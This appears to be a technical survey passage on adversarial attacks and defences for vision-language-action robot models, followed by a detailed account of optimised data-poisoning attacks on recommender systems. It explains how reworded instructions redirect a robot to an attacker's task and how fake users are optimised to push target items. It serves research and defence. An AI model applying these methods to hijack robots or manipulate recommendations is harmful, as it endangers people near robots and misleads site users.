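Attackers can also alter the robot's written instruction. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Jones and colleagues used gradients to find text that, when added to an instruction, made OpenVLA output movements the attacker chose and keep doing so as the images changed. The 2026 paper's own attack makes the robot complete a different task, such as putting a bowl on a plate instead of a stove. The altered instruction must stay close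 to the original and must not mention the attacker's goal.

The attacker finds such a wording by running the robot with candidate instructions and recording what its camera sees. For each image, a program compares the movement the candidate produces with the movements the model would make under the original instruction and under a plain statement of the attacker's goal. It favours candidates whose movements are closer to those for the attacker's goal. The runs are necessary because an early change in movement alters every later image, so a wording that looks promising on the first image may fail later. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of the nine model designs tested. It made the robot finish a task the attacker had chosen, whereas most of the patches only made tasks fail.

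## What remains after an attack on a robot ends, and the defences tried

Most tests of adversarial patches leave the patch in view for the whole task, so they don't show whether the robot could still finish if someone removed the patch, or a defence blocked it, after the arm had moved to the wrong place. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing the patch partway through simulated tasks. The results also show how quickly a defence has to act.

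### How much of the damage lasts

Wu and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs movements in 0.4-second chunks of eight steps. They used the embedding disruption patch attack (EDPA) from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025), whose patch pushes the model's visual features away from their normal values. With the patch in view throughout, success on the suite of long tasks fell from 91% to 9%.

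In the main experiment, the program started counting chunks when the patch first changed the model's movements more than a random picture normally would for two decisions in a row. After a set number of further chunks, it deleted the patch and let the same model continue with the remaining steps. The researchers ran four comparisons from the same starting positions. Two of these used no patch, and the program instead added errors directly to the robot's movements, with the same average size at each decision as the error the adversarial patch had caused.

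The table shows how often the robot still finished the task when the disturbance stopped after five chunks, or two seconds.

| Disturbance before the removal | Explanation it tests | Long tasks | Shorter tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | – | 36.2% | 39.3% |
| None | Too few steps remained | 100% | 100% |
| Random picture, same size and place | The patch hid part of the scene | 95.7% | 93.3% |
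| Errors of equal size, new random direction each time | The errors were large | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Errors of equal size, one fixed random direction | The errors kept pushing the same way | 87.0% | 85.4% |

None of these explanations is enough by itself. Recovery on long tasks was still 50.7 percentage points lower with the patch than with the fixed-direction errors (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). The damage also grew with time. When the patch disappeared as soon as it began to affect the movements, the robot still finished 77.9% of the long tasks.

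The comparison depends on restarting each rollout from exactly the right state. The simulator's standard save file left out the gripper's last internal command and some details of the scene, so restarted rollouts drifted from the originals. Wu and colleagues added the missing information and checked that an undisturbed restart reproduced every movement.

The tasks remained physically possible after the attack. No object left the workspace, and every failed rollout ran out of steps. On the long tasks, the attacked arm touched the scene more often than the others, but on the shorter tasks there was hardly any contact, so collisions cannot be the general explanation. Wu and colleagues leave the cause open. The artificial errors may have matched the patch's errors in total size but not in how they were divided among the arm's movements. An error in the gripper's height, for example, may do more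 harm than an equally large error in its rotation.

The original OpenVLA, which outputs one movement at a time, showed a similar effect. After the same two seconds, recovery was 39.4 percentage points lower with the adversarial patch than with a random picture. That test had only 33 matched rollouts and did not include the artificial errors.

### Why a defence has to act early

Wu and colleagues also trained a recovery adapter, a small set of extra weights for the model. They collected scenes from attacked rollouts in which the robot would succeed if the patch disappeared but fail if it stayed. The adapter learned to make the model respond to the patched image as it would to the same scene without the patch.

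The test used new patches from the same attack. The patch stayed in view, and the adapter switched on after one or five chunks. The table gives success rates, with ordinary adversarial training on patched images for comparison.

| Defence | Long tasks, after 1 chunk | After 5 chunks | Shorter tasks, after 1 chunk | After 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Adversarial training | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
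| Recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Training on attacked rollouts was not clearly better than ordinary adversarial training. Waiting another 1.6 seconds to switch cut the success of both methods by about half. The comparison used only 26 long-task and 28 shorter-task rollouts, all chosen because recovery was still possible. The researchers set the switching time themselves, whereas a working system would need a detector that reacts to the patch quickly enough.

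### Comparing the camera with the joints

Sensors in a robot's joints measure their angles, so the robot can locate its arm without a camera. This sense of body position is called proprioception. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) use these sensors to check the model's visual perception. They noticed that patches which transfer between tasks tend to disrupt the model's perception of the robot itself, an effect that VLA-Hijack is designed to cause.

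The program first calculates where the wrist and gripper should appear in the image, using the joint angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's position. It then estimates where the model sees them. From clean images, it has learned which visual features are typical of the robot and which are typical of the background. It divides the new image into squares and gives each square $k$ a weight $w_k$, which is higher the more its features resemble the robot. The weights add up to 1. With $r_k$ for the distance from square $k$ to the nearest square where the arm should be, the inconsistency score is

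$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,r_k^2}$$

If all the weight lies where the arm should be, the score is zero. If a patch eight squares away receives a tenth of the weight, the score rises to $\sqrt{0.1 \times 64}$, or about 2.5.

When the score passes a threshold, the program uses the score's gradient with respect to the image to find the squares most responsible, excluding those where the arm should be. It then stops the vision encoder from using these squares, one at a time, until the score falls below the threshold or the program reaches a limit. This requires no retraining or examples of attacks.

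The check detected 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images. A rollout can contain hundreds of images, so a few false alarms per rollout would be normal, but they did not noticeably reduce success on clean tasks. The table shows average success over the four LIBERO suites, with 100 rollouts per suite.

| Attack | OpenVLA, undefended | OpenVLA, defended | π0, undefended | π0, defended |
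|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 68% | 92% | 91.8% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2% | 62.3% | 21.3% | 89.3% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 63% | 76.3% | 91.5% |
| EDPA | 0.3% | 62% | 81.5% | 92.3% |
| Picture of a second arm | 4% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 83% |

The picture of a second arm is a useful test because it looks natural. Five detectors that use only the image mostly did little better than guessing on it. A real robot arm running OpenVLA put a toy duck into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch but no defence, and 16 of 20 with both. The check detected the attack in all 20 defended trials.

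Wang and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks on OpenVLA, both based on the largest-deviation objective. One penalised changes to the features of the real arm. The other added the inconsistency score itself to the attacker's loss, so that the optimiser searched for harmful patches with a low score. In both attacks, a small penalty left the patch harmful but easy to detect, and a large one made it no more harmful than random noise.

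These results are encouraging but cover only one attack objective, one model and one suite of tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch could change how the model perceives an object without disturbing how it perceives the arm. The patches that Liu and colleagues placed beneath task objects might work this way, but Wang and colleagues did not test them.

The defence also relies on the attacker being unable to falsify the joint readings and on the camera being in the position the program was set up for. In simulation, turning the camera by five degrees usually raised the score too. An alarm would be useful if someone had knocked the camera, but hiding parts of the image would not fix the problem.

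### Editing the image or the model's internal state

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses the joint angles and a calibrated camera, but it looks for a patch by finding regions that keep attracting the model's attention, discounting those explained by the arm. Its program then tries nine edits on each region, such as blurring it, greying it out or filling it in from its surroundings. The program ranks an edit higher if it draws attention away from the region and makes the model more certain of its next movement. Attention to the rest of the scene must also stay similar under a different kind of edit. The program keeps the chosen edit for up to 20 movements before testing the options again.

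RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate under the largest-deviation patch from 0% to 52.9%. An earlier method for removing patches from images reached 40.8% in the same test. The consistency check averaged 64.3% against the same kind of attack, but the two studies used different patch positions and numbers of rollouts, so the comparison is rough. Against three other attacks, RECLAIM reached 38.3% to 54.6%. On a second model, NORA, it raised success only from 37.1% to 40.1%.

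The defence probably also reduced success on ordinary long tasks. Without a patch, success fell from 50% to 30%, a difference of only four successes in 20 rollouts. But it also fell by 25 percentage points over 60 rollouts with a plain grey patch, and by the same amount with a scrambled one.

RECLAIM took 0.55 seconds per movement on average, compared with 0.27 seconds for the undefended model. Most of the added time came from testing the edits, and each test took 5.9 seconds. A simulator can be paused during a test, but a real robot would have to stop or keep moving without an updated defence. A patch that appeared just after a test could go untreated for almost 20 movements, which is about a second at the simulator's usual speed. Zhu and colleagues made all their patches in advance, so the results do not show how RECLAIM would perform against an adaptive attack.

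Another approach changes the model's internal state instead of the image. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an internal state as a short list of active features. One feature was more active when the patch was present. The defence subtracts part of this feature whenever a simple detector flags an attack.

Subtracting one feature when a detector found the patch raised the success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, from 26.0% to 32.4% in rollouts where the patch appeared ten times. Replacing the detector with perfect knowledge of when the patch was present gave 29.2%, so the detector was not the main problem. Removing one feature evidently leaves most of the attack's effect in place. Subtracting the feature all the time cut success without a patch from 54.4% to 35.2%.

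### CertVLA and a proof for continuous movements

None of these tests can rule out a better patch. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts a certified defence designed for image classifiers. The defence covers parts of the camera image with blank squares, called masks. If a mask hides the whole patch, the patch cannot affect what the model does.

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the masks have to overlap enough that at least one covers it completely. For example, if masks 75 pixels wide are placed every 38 pixels, one of them will cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

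The program applies one mask, $i$, and computes the movements $A_i$. It then adds a second mask, $j$, computes the movements $A_{ij}$, and repeats this for every possible second mask. One of these second masks must hide the patch. With that mask in place, the image is the same as it would have been without a patch, so the attacker can't affect the resulting movements. The robot carries out $A_i$ if it agrees with every $A_{ij}$, because it then also agrees with the movements the attacker can't affect. The program can check this without identifying which mask hides the patch.

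With a classifier, two answers agree if they have the same label. A robot's movements are continuous and almost never match exactly, so CertVLA needs a tolerance:

$$d(A_{ij},A_i) \le \tau\,(Q_{ij}+\varepsilon)$$

$d$ is the average difference between the two sets of movements, as a share of the largest possible difference. $Q_{ij}$ is the 95th percentile of that difference for the same two masks on clean rollouts, $\tau$ is a multiplier shared by all pairs, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the tolerance above zero. A second mask that hides the gripper normally changes the movements more than one that hides empty table. If $Q$ is 0.04 for the pair with the gripper mask and 0.01 for the pair with the table mask, a multiplier of 1.5 allows differences of up to 0.06 and 0.015.

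Lu and colleagues tested the defence in LIBERO against patches and against adversarial textures, which cover the surface of an object. A rollout counts as defended if the robot completes the task, and as certified if every decision also passes the test.

| Model | Patch: defended | Patch: certified | Texture: defended | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on doubly masked images | 94% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
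| OpenVLA-OFT | 94% | 94% | 78% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

A real robot arm running π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without an adversarial patch and four of ten with one. CertVLA raised success under attack to six of ten, with three certified. With so few trials, this improvement could easily be due to chance.

The proof covers any pattern on the patch, including one made by an attacker who knows the defence. The patch may move between decisions, as long as it fits within the stated size in each camera image. For every certified decision, the proof guarantees that the robot's movements are close to those the model would choose with the patch hidden.

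The proof assumes, but does not establish, that the robot will complete the task whenever all its movements stay within the tolerance. Small permitted errors could add up over a rollout, or hiding the patch could also hide something the robot needs to see.

The certified rates count the rollouts that passed under the attacks tested. Unlike certified accuracy for an image classifier, they are not guaranteed minimums, because another patch could make the masked predictions disagree more often and leave more rollouts without a certificate.

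The certificate's strength also depends on how the researchers set the multiplier $\tau$. They chose a value that at least half of new clean rollouts should satisfy at every decision, so up to half may go uncertified even without an attack. Certifying more of them would require a larger $\tau$, which would allow the movements to differ more. If the test rollouts resembled the calibration rollouts, only about half should pass, but up to 98% were certified on individual suites, so the two sets probably differed in some way.

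The method also takes a lot of computation. An 8 by 8 grid has 64 masks, which gives up to 4,096 pairs to check for each decision. The program rejects a first mask as soon as one second mask disagrees, and finishes when a first mask passes every check. Even if the first mask it tries passes, the program needs about 65 runs of the model. At the 0.27 seconds per run that Zhu and colleagues measured for OpenVLA, 65 runs in sequence would take about 17 seconds, and 4,096 would take about 18 minutes. Running many images at once would shorten this, and models that output several movements per decision need fewer checks.

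### Retraining the visual encoder

Robust fine-tuning does its extra computation before the robot goes into use. Xu and colleagues' version changes only the visual encoder, training it to produce the same features with a patch as without one. With $E_0$ for the original encoder, $E$ for the new one, $v$ for a clean image and $v_\delta$ for the same image with a patch, training minimises the average of

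$$\alpha\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|E(v_\delta)-E_0(v)\|^2$$

The first term preserves the encoder's normal behaviour, and the second trains it to ignore the patch. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two. The training program keeps updating the patch and regularly starts a new one, so that the encoder learns to resist more than one pattern.

This defence lowered OpenVLA's average failure rate under EDPA from 100% to 65.8%, but the model still failed 91.2% of long tasks. On clean tasks, the average failure rate rose slightly, from 25.3% to 26.8%. It rose by about four and five percentage points on two suites, and a decrease on another partly offset those increases.

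*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a patch that draws the model's attention away from the parts of the image it needs for choosing movements. Xu and colleagues' defence hardly helped against this patch, and the average failure rate was 96.6%. Zhang and colleagues' own defence, SARF, retrains the encoder with a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. The encoder must preserve the teacher's features, the teacher's attention when choosing movements, and the relations between the features of task-relevant objects.

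SARF reduced the average failure rate under attack from 100% to 28.6%, even after the researchers optimised the patch again for the defended model. Failures on clean tasks rose only from 23.2% to 23.5%. Without matching to the teacher's attention, the failure rate under attack on one suite was 87.5% instead of 17%. However, the new patch used the same attack objective as before, and SARF directly counters that objective's effect on attention, so an attacker with a different objective might do better.

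Zhang and colleagues tested three tasks on a real robot arm, running 100 trials of each. The average success rate was 72% without a patch and 23% with a printed one. Xu and colleagues' defence raised the success rate under attack to 40.7%, and SARF raised it to 65%. This is the largest real-robot test among these defences, but it does not include the retrained models' success rates without a patch.

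Fine-tuning for every new task takes a lot of compute. In a later study, *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the same group therefore tried reusing the weight changes from fine-tuning. They subtracted an encoder's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and added the difference to the encoder of a model trained for other tasks. This requires both encoders to have the same design and starting weights.

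The group combined the changes learned on two suites. Simply averaging them worked poorly, probably because they pointed in nearly unrelated directions and partly cancelled. For example, the average of two equally long changes at right angles is only 71% as long as either one. Restoring the average to the original length raised OpenVLA-OFT's success on long tasks from 62% to 79.4% under patches made for the undefended model. Without patches, success on long tasks was 92.4%, compared with 93.2% before the defence.

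The researchers then optimised new patches against each defended model. Success on long tasks fell from 79.4% to 46.6% with the transferred defence, and from 85.2% to 43.8% with Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning on the long tasks themselves. Fine-tuning still helped, since the undefended model succeeded only 10% of the time, but it helped much less than tests with the earlier patches had suggested.

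How well fine-tuning protected a model also depended on the attack used in training. On one suite, an OpenVLA model fine-tuned against EDPA succeeded 60.4% of the time under EDPA but only 2.8% of the time under the attention-based patch. SARF kept success above 70% under both attacks.

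## Optimising fake users to poison a recommender system

All the attacks on robots altered an input to a trained model, such as an observation, a camera image or an instruction. On a shopping or video site, the equivalent would be changing a real user's history, which means breaking into that person's account. It is much easier to register fake users, have them rate or click on chosen items, and wait for the site to retrain its recommender on everyone's data. If the attack works, the attacker's chosen item, called the target item, starts to appear in real users' recommendations. This is a poisoning attack, and its budget limits the number of fake users and the number of items each one rates.

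The data an attacker needs are often public. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) gives Amazon's product ratings as an example. It also cites a report that each extra star raises a seller's revenue by 5% to 9%, which gives sellers a motive to manipulate ratings.

### How a recommender fills in missing ratings

Collaborative filtering predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of other users. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Nearly all the cells are empty, and the method estimates the missing values.

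Matrix factorisation is a common way to do this. It describes each user $u$ by a short list of numbers $x_u$ and each item $i$ by a list $y_i$ of the same length. These numbers are called factors. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. A user with factors (1.5, 0.5) and a film with factors (2, 1) give a predicted rating of 3.5. Training chooses the factors that minimise

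$$\sum_{(u,i)} \big(r_{ui} - x_u^{\top} y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \|x_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|y_i\|^2\Big)$$

where the first sum covers the known ratings $r_{ui}$, and the regularisation weight $\lambda$ keeps the factors small. The system then recommends the items with the highest predicted ratings among those the user has not yet rated.

Each item has one list of factors, which the system uses for every user, so a fake rating that changes the list changes the item's predicted rating for everyone.

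Suppose each list holds a single number. Three real users have a factor of 1 and have rated an item 2, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the users' factors stay fixed, training sets the item factor $v$ to the value that minimises $3(2-v)^2 + v^2$. The slope is zero when $6 - 3v = v$, so $v$ is 6/4, or 1.5. If a fake user with a factor of 1 rates the item 5, $v$ becomes 11/5, or 2.2. For any fake rating $r$, $v$ is $(6+r)/5$, so the gradient the attacker needs, the change in $v$ per rating point, is 0.2.

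The fake user's own factor matters as much as the rating. With a factor of 0, the same rating of 5 would leave the item at 1.5, and with a factor of −1 it would push the item down to 0.2. Fake users therefore also rate other items, called filler items, so that the system treats them as people with particular tastes. In 2004, Shyong Lam and John Riedl described two simple attacks that pick filler items at random, and researchers still use them as baselines. The random attack draws filler ratings from the distribution of all ratings on the site, while the average attack draws each one from the distribution of ratings for that item.

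### One optimisation inside another

Optimised attacks replace these rules with a search for the most effective fake data. With $X$ for the real data, $\hat{X}$ for the fake data and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the problem is

$$\min_{\hat{X}}\; L_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(\theta^*(\hat{X})\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\hat{X}) = \arg\min_{\theta}\big[L_{\mathrm{train}}(X,\theta) + L_{\mathrm{train}}(\hat{X},\theta)\big]$$

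In the inner problem, the site trains its model as usual, treating real and fake users alike. In the outer problem, the attacker optimises the fake users to minimise a loss that depends only on the trained model's predictions for real users.

Researchers usually measure success by the hit rate, the share of real users whose list of recommendations includes the target item. Raising a predicted rating from 1.5 to 2.2 gains nothing if tenth place on the user's list requires a 4. The hit rate also changes in jumps, so attackers need a smooth loss in its place. Tang and colleagues use the loss of an image classifier, with the target item $t$ as the correct answer for every real user:

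$$L_{\mathrm{atk}} = -\sum_{u}\log\frac{\exp(\hat{r}_{ut})}{\sum_i \exp(\hat{r}_{ui})}$$

where $\hat{r}_{ui}$ is the predicted score of item $i$ for user $u$.

Trying every possible set of fake data is infeasible. In Tang and colleagues' main test, each of 131 fake users could click or not click on each of about 14,000 venues, which gives about 1.8 million yes-or-no choices. Gradient descent avoids the search but requires calculating how the trained parameters change when the fake data change.

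### Using the conditions that hold after training

When training has finished, the slope of the training loss is zero. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, used this fact to get the gradient without following the training itself. If a fake rating changes slightly, the item's factors must shift by just enough to bring the slope back to zero. For the rating $\hat{x}_{vj}$ that fake user $v$ gives to item $j$, this leads to

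$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \hat{x}_{vj}} = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{u} x_u x_u^{\top}\Big)^{-1} x_v$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the sum covers everyone who rated the item, real or fake. In the example, the bracket is 1 + 4 = 5 and $x_v$ is 1, so the formula gives 1/5, the same 0.2 as before.

The attack retrains the model, computes this gradient, changes the fake ratings a little, clips them to the permitted range and repeats. The formula is approximate because it holds the real users' factors fixed, although retraining changes them too. If the three users in the example had rated nothing else, refitting their factors once the item's factor is 2.2 would bring each down to about 0.75, and the predicted rating would fall to 1.66.

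Li and colleagues considered attackers who want to promote or demote an item, make all predictions worse, or pursue a mixture of the two goals. On MovieLens, a collection of 20 million film ratings by 138,000 users, optimised fake users did more damage than fake users with random ratings. A second version of the attack also rewarded ratings close to those that real users give. It was slightly less damaging, but a statistical test could no longer distinguish its fake users' choice of films from real users' choices.

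### Choosing which users to win over

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example disappeared, again without retraining. For the rating that user $k$ gave to item $j$, the effect on the predicted rating of the target item for user $o$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\,\nabla_\theta \hat{r}_{ot}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_{kj}$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of ratings, $\ell_{kj}$ is the training loss on the removed rating, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves. In the example, before the attack, the estimated item factor after removing one real user's rating is 1.375, while retraining without that rating would give 1.333.

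The same calculation can estimate the effect of adding or changing a rating, so it could supply the attacker's gradient. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead takes the gradient from the optimality conditions, as Li and colleagues did. It uses influence functions to pick the 400 real users whose ratings most affect the predictions for the target item, and the attack tries to promote the item only to those users. The attack's loss compares the target item with each item on a user's current recommendation list, so it optimises the item's rank instead of its predicted rating.

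They tested the attack on ratings from Yelp (11,534 users and 25,229 items) and Amazon Digital Music (8,844 users and 15,442 items). The attacker had full knowledge of the recommender, and each fake user rated 20 filler items. The table shows the percentage of real users whose top ten recommendations included the target item, averaged over ten randomly chosen targets.

| Attack | Yelp, 0.5% fake users | Yelp, 1% | Music, 0.5% | Music, 1% |
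|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Li and colleagues, gradient attack | 16.2% | 41.6% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Li and colleagues, imitating real users | 17.6% | 41.0% | 10.2% | 19.9% |
| New loss, all real users | 23.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 24.9% |
| New loss, 400 random users | 16.5% | 41.7% | 9.4% | 20.5% |
| New loss, 400 influential users | 22.6% | 44.2% | 15.2% | 25.7% |

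On Yelp, about 58 fake accounts were enough to get an arbitrary item recommended to more than a fifth of the users. Using influence functions to choose influential users, instead of optimising for everyone, changed the hit rate by less than two percentage points, and in one case lowered it. Most of the improvement over Li and colleagues came from a loss that matches the way the system builds its recommendation lists.

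### Differentiating through the training steps

Tang and colleagues used a more direct method, called unrolling. Training is a series of gradient steps, each of which is a calculation that a program can differentiate. The attacker can therefore record all the steps and pass the gradient back through them to the fake data.

In the example with the fake user, a training step with a step size of 0.05 replaces $v$ by $0.5v + 0.6 + 0.1r$. If the fake rating $r$ is 5 and the item's factor $v$ starts at zero, $v$ becomes 1.1, then 1.65, then about 1.93, and approaches 2.2. Its derivative with respect to $r$ becomes 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, and approaches 0.2. An attacker who backpropagates through only the last step would get 0.1, half the true gradient of 0.2, and one who backpropagates through the last two would get 0.15, three quarters of it.

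Following every training step takes a lot of memory, because the program has to store the model's parameters at each one. Tang and colleagues tested a shortcut that unrolls only the last few steps, using artificial data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. The hit rate fell from 56.8% when they unrolled all 100 steps to 36.8% when they unrolled only the last five.

They used the method to criticise earlier work. The full gradient has two parts:

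$$\nabla_{\hat{X}} L_{\mathrm{atk}} = \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial \hat{X}} + \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial \theta^*}\,\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat{X}}$$

The first part is the direct effect of the fake data on the predictions, and the second is the effect through the trained parameters. Li and colleagues' formula includes some of the second part, because it accounts for how the item's factors respond to fake ratings. It gives exactly the right answer in the one-number example, but it omits the response of the real users' factors. Tang and colleagues' claim that earlier attacks, including those of Li and Fang, left out the second part completely is therefore too strong.

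The omission still seems to matter in practice. On real data, fake users made by unrolling matrix factorisation worked better against most other recommenders than those made with the older approximation. Unrolling mostly did not help when the surrogate was instead a neural network that takes the fake data as a direct input.

Repeated retraining is even slower with deep recommenders. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) judged it impractical to differentiate through the retraining. Instead, they trained a copy of the recommender with an extra loss that favours the target item, so that the copy resembled a system after a successful attack. They then used the items this copy would recommend to a new fake user as that user's filler items. With 5% fake users on MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings, the attacked system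 recommended the target to 0.99% of real users, about 1.2 times the best rate of the older attacks.

### Turning decimals into ratings and clicks

Gradient steps produce values such as 0.37, but a site accepts only whole stars or clicks. Each attack loses something in the conversion.

When the data are clicks, Tang and colleagues turn every optimised value of at least 0.2 into a click and drop the rest. An optimisation step that raises a value from 0.19 to 0.21 therefore adds a click, but one that raises it from 0.25 to 0.45 has no effect on the final clicks. They suggest trying several thresholds and keeping the one that works best.

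The gradient attack of Li and colleagues picks the filler items at random and optimises only the ratings. In 2020, Fang and colleagues instead optimised a value for every item, kept the 20 items with the highest values as fillers, and discarded the values. They then gave the target item the top rating and each filler a random rating close to the filler's own average. This makes the fake users look more ordinary but loses part of what the optimiser found. If the optimiser had given the item in the example a 5 and the random draw gave it a 2, the item's factor would be 1.6 instead of 2.2.

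### Where "580 times" comes from

An often striking figure in this field comes from a recommender without trained factors. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a system that links each user to the items they have rated. To make recommendations, it simulates a random walk that starts at the user, moves along the links, favours higher ratings, and returns to the start with a probability of 0.3 at each step. The items that the walk visits most often go on the list. The visit probabilities $p_u$ satisfy

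$$p_u = (1-\alpha)\,Q\,p_u + \alpha\,e_u$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of returning, $Q$ contains the probabilities of moving along each link, and $e_u$ marks the starting user. Differentiating both sides gives an equation for how the visits change with a fake rating, and the program solves it by repeated substitution.

The paper reports that adding 1% fake users could get a target item recommended to 580 times as many people, raising the hit rate from 0.01% to 5.76%. The test used Amazon Instant Video data with 5,073 users and top-ten recommendation lists. The target items had at most five ratings, and the attacker knew the algorithm and its settings.

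| Data and target items | No attack | Average attack | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Video, unpopular | 0.01% | 3.23% | 5.76% |
| Instant Video, random | 0.19% | 3.97% | 6.25% |
| MovieLens, unpopular | 0% | 0% | 0.42% |
| MovieLens, random | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.69% |

The 580-fold increase is so large mainly because almost nobody had seen these items before. The average attack, which needs no gradients, already multiplied their audience by more than 300. Optimisation then made the attack 1.8 times as effective. On MovieLens, where 943 users had rated far more of the items, the same share of fake users added only about four people to the audience, but the simple rules added none.

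### When the attacker cannot see the recommender

Sites rarely publish their algorithms, so an attacker usually optimises fake users on a surrogate model and relies on the attack transferring to the real system. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls the setting grey-box when the attacker has the users' ratings but not the model.

Optimised fake users can lose their whole advantage over random ones when they are used against a different recommender from the one they were designed for. In 2018, Fang and colleagues optimised fake users against a random-walk recommender and tested them on a matrix-factorisation one. On the Amazon Instant Video dataset, with 1% fake users, the target item was recommended to 41.6% of real users, compared with 41.4% for the random attack. The matrix-factorisation system was extremely easy to poison, and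 using gradients gave no noticeable benefit.

Tang and colleagues had more success on Gowalla, a record of 13,100 users' visits to 14,000 venues. They optimised 131 fake users, 1% of the total, using a matrix factorisation model, then trained other recommenders on the poisoned data. Neural collaborative filtering passes user and venue factors through a neural network, Mult-VAE compresses and reconstructs a user's visits, and ItemCF compares venues by how many visitors they share. The table shows how often at least one of five target venues appeared in a user's top 50 recommendations before and after the attack.

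| Popularity of targets | Matrix factorisation (surrogate) | Neural collaborative filtering | Mult-VAE | ItemCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 10.1% → 14.1% | 11.8% → 12.5% | 9.6% → 16.8% | 15.0% → 25.5% |
| Next 20% | 3.5% → 5.9% | 2.9% → 5.8% | 2.3% → 3.7% | 2.2% → 8.1% |
| Next 25% | 0.7% → 2.9% | 1.1% → 2.6% | 0.9% → 1.2% | 1.7% → 2.3% |
| Bottom half | 0.05% → 1.8% | 0.2% → 1.8% | 0.3% → 1.1% | 0.7% → 1.9% |

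The attack raised every figure, and on popular venues it worked better against two of the hidden models than against the surrogate. Unpopular venues had the largest proportional gains but reached few people. Tang and colleagues suggest that unpopular items start farther from real users in factor space, so the fake users have to move them farther.

### Optimising for the worst nearby model

An attack can also fit its surrogate too closely. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tang and colleagues' attack on MovieLens-1M with matrix factorisation as the surrogate. The attack raised the top-ten hit rate by 32% on the surrogate but by only 16% to 22% on three other recommenders.

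Their remedy is to optimise the fake data for a slightly altered surrogate, chosen to make the attack fail as badly as possible:

$$\min_{\hat{X}}\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(\theta^*(\hat{X})+\Delta\big)$$

The change $\Delta$ to the trained parameters has a limited length $\epsilon$. Finding the worst one exactly would be slow, so the program takes a single step of that length in the direction in which the attack loss rises fastest:

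$$\Delta \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{atk}}\|}$$

(The paper's printed formula for this step multiplies the gradient by its length, but its proof divides by it.) The program then computes the gradient for the fake data at the shifted parameters. This adds one backward pass to each round, which takes little computation compared with retraining the surrogate.

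Suppose one set of fake users has an attack loss of 1.0 on the surrogate with a slope of 5, and another has a loss of 1.1 with a slope of 1. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, the worst nearby losses are about 1.25 and 1.15. An ordinary attack would select the first set because its loss is lower, but the sharpness-aware attack selects the second, which has the lower worst nearby loss and whose effect depends less on the surrogate's exact parameters.

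Xie and colleagues prove that this limits the attack loss on a hidden model if the hidden model's parameters lie within $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's. There is little reason to expect the parameters to be that close. Matrix factorisation makes identical predictions if all the user and item factors rotate together, so even two equally good copies of the same model can have parameters far apart. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

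The main experiments used 1% fake users, no fake-account detection and no robust training. The table shows how often at least one of five target films appeared in a real user's top 20 recommendations on MovieLens-1M, averaged over ten runs. BPR learns factors by comparing pairs of items, and the last three models in the table pass information along the links between users and items.

| Recommender | No attack | Tang and colleagues' attack | Sharpness-aware version | Gain over Tang and colleagues |
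|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (surrogate) | 6.1% | 7.4% | 7.8% | 5% |
| BPR | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% | 30% |
| LightGCN | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% | 31% |
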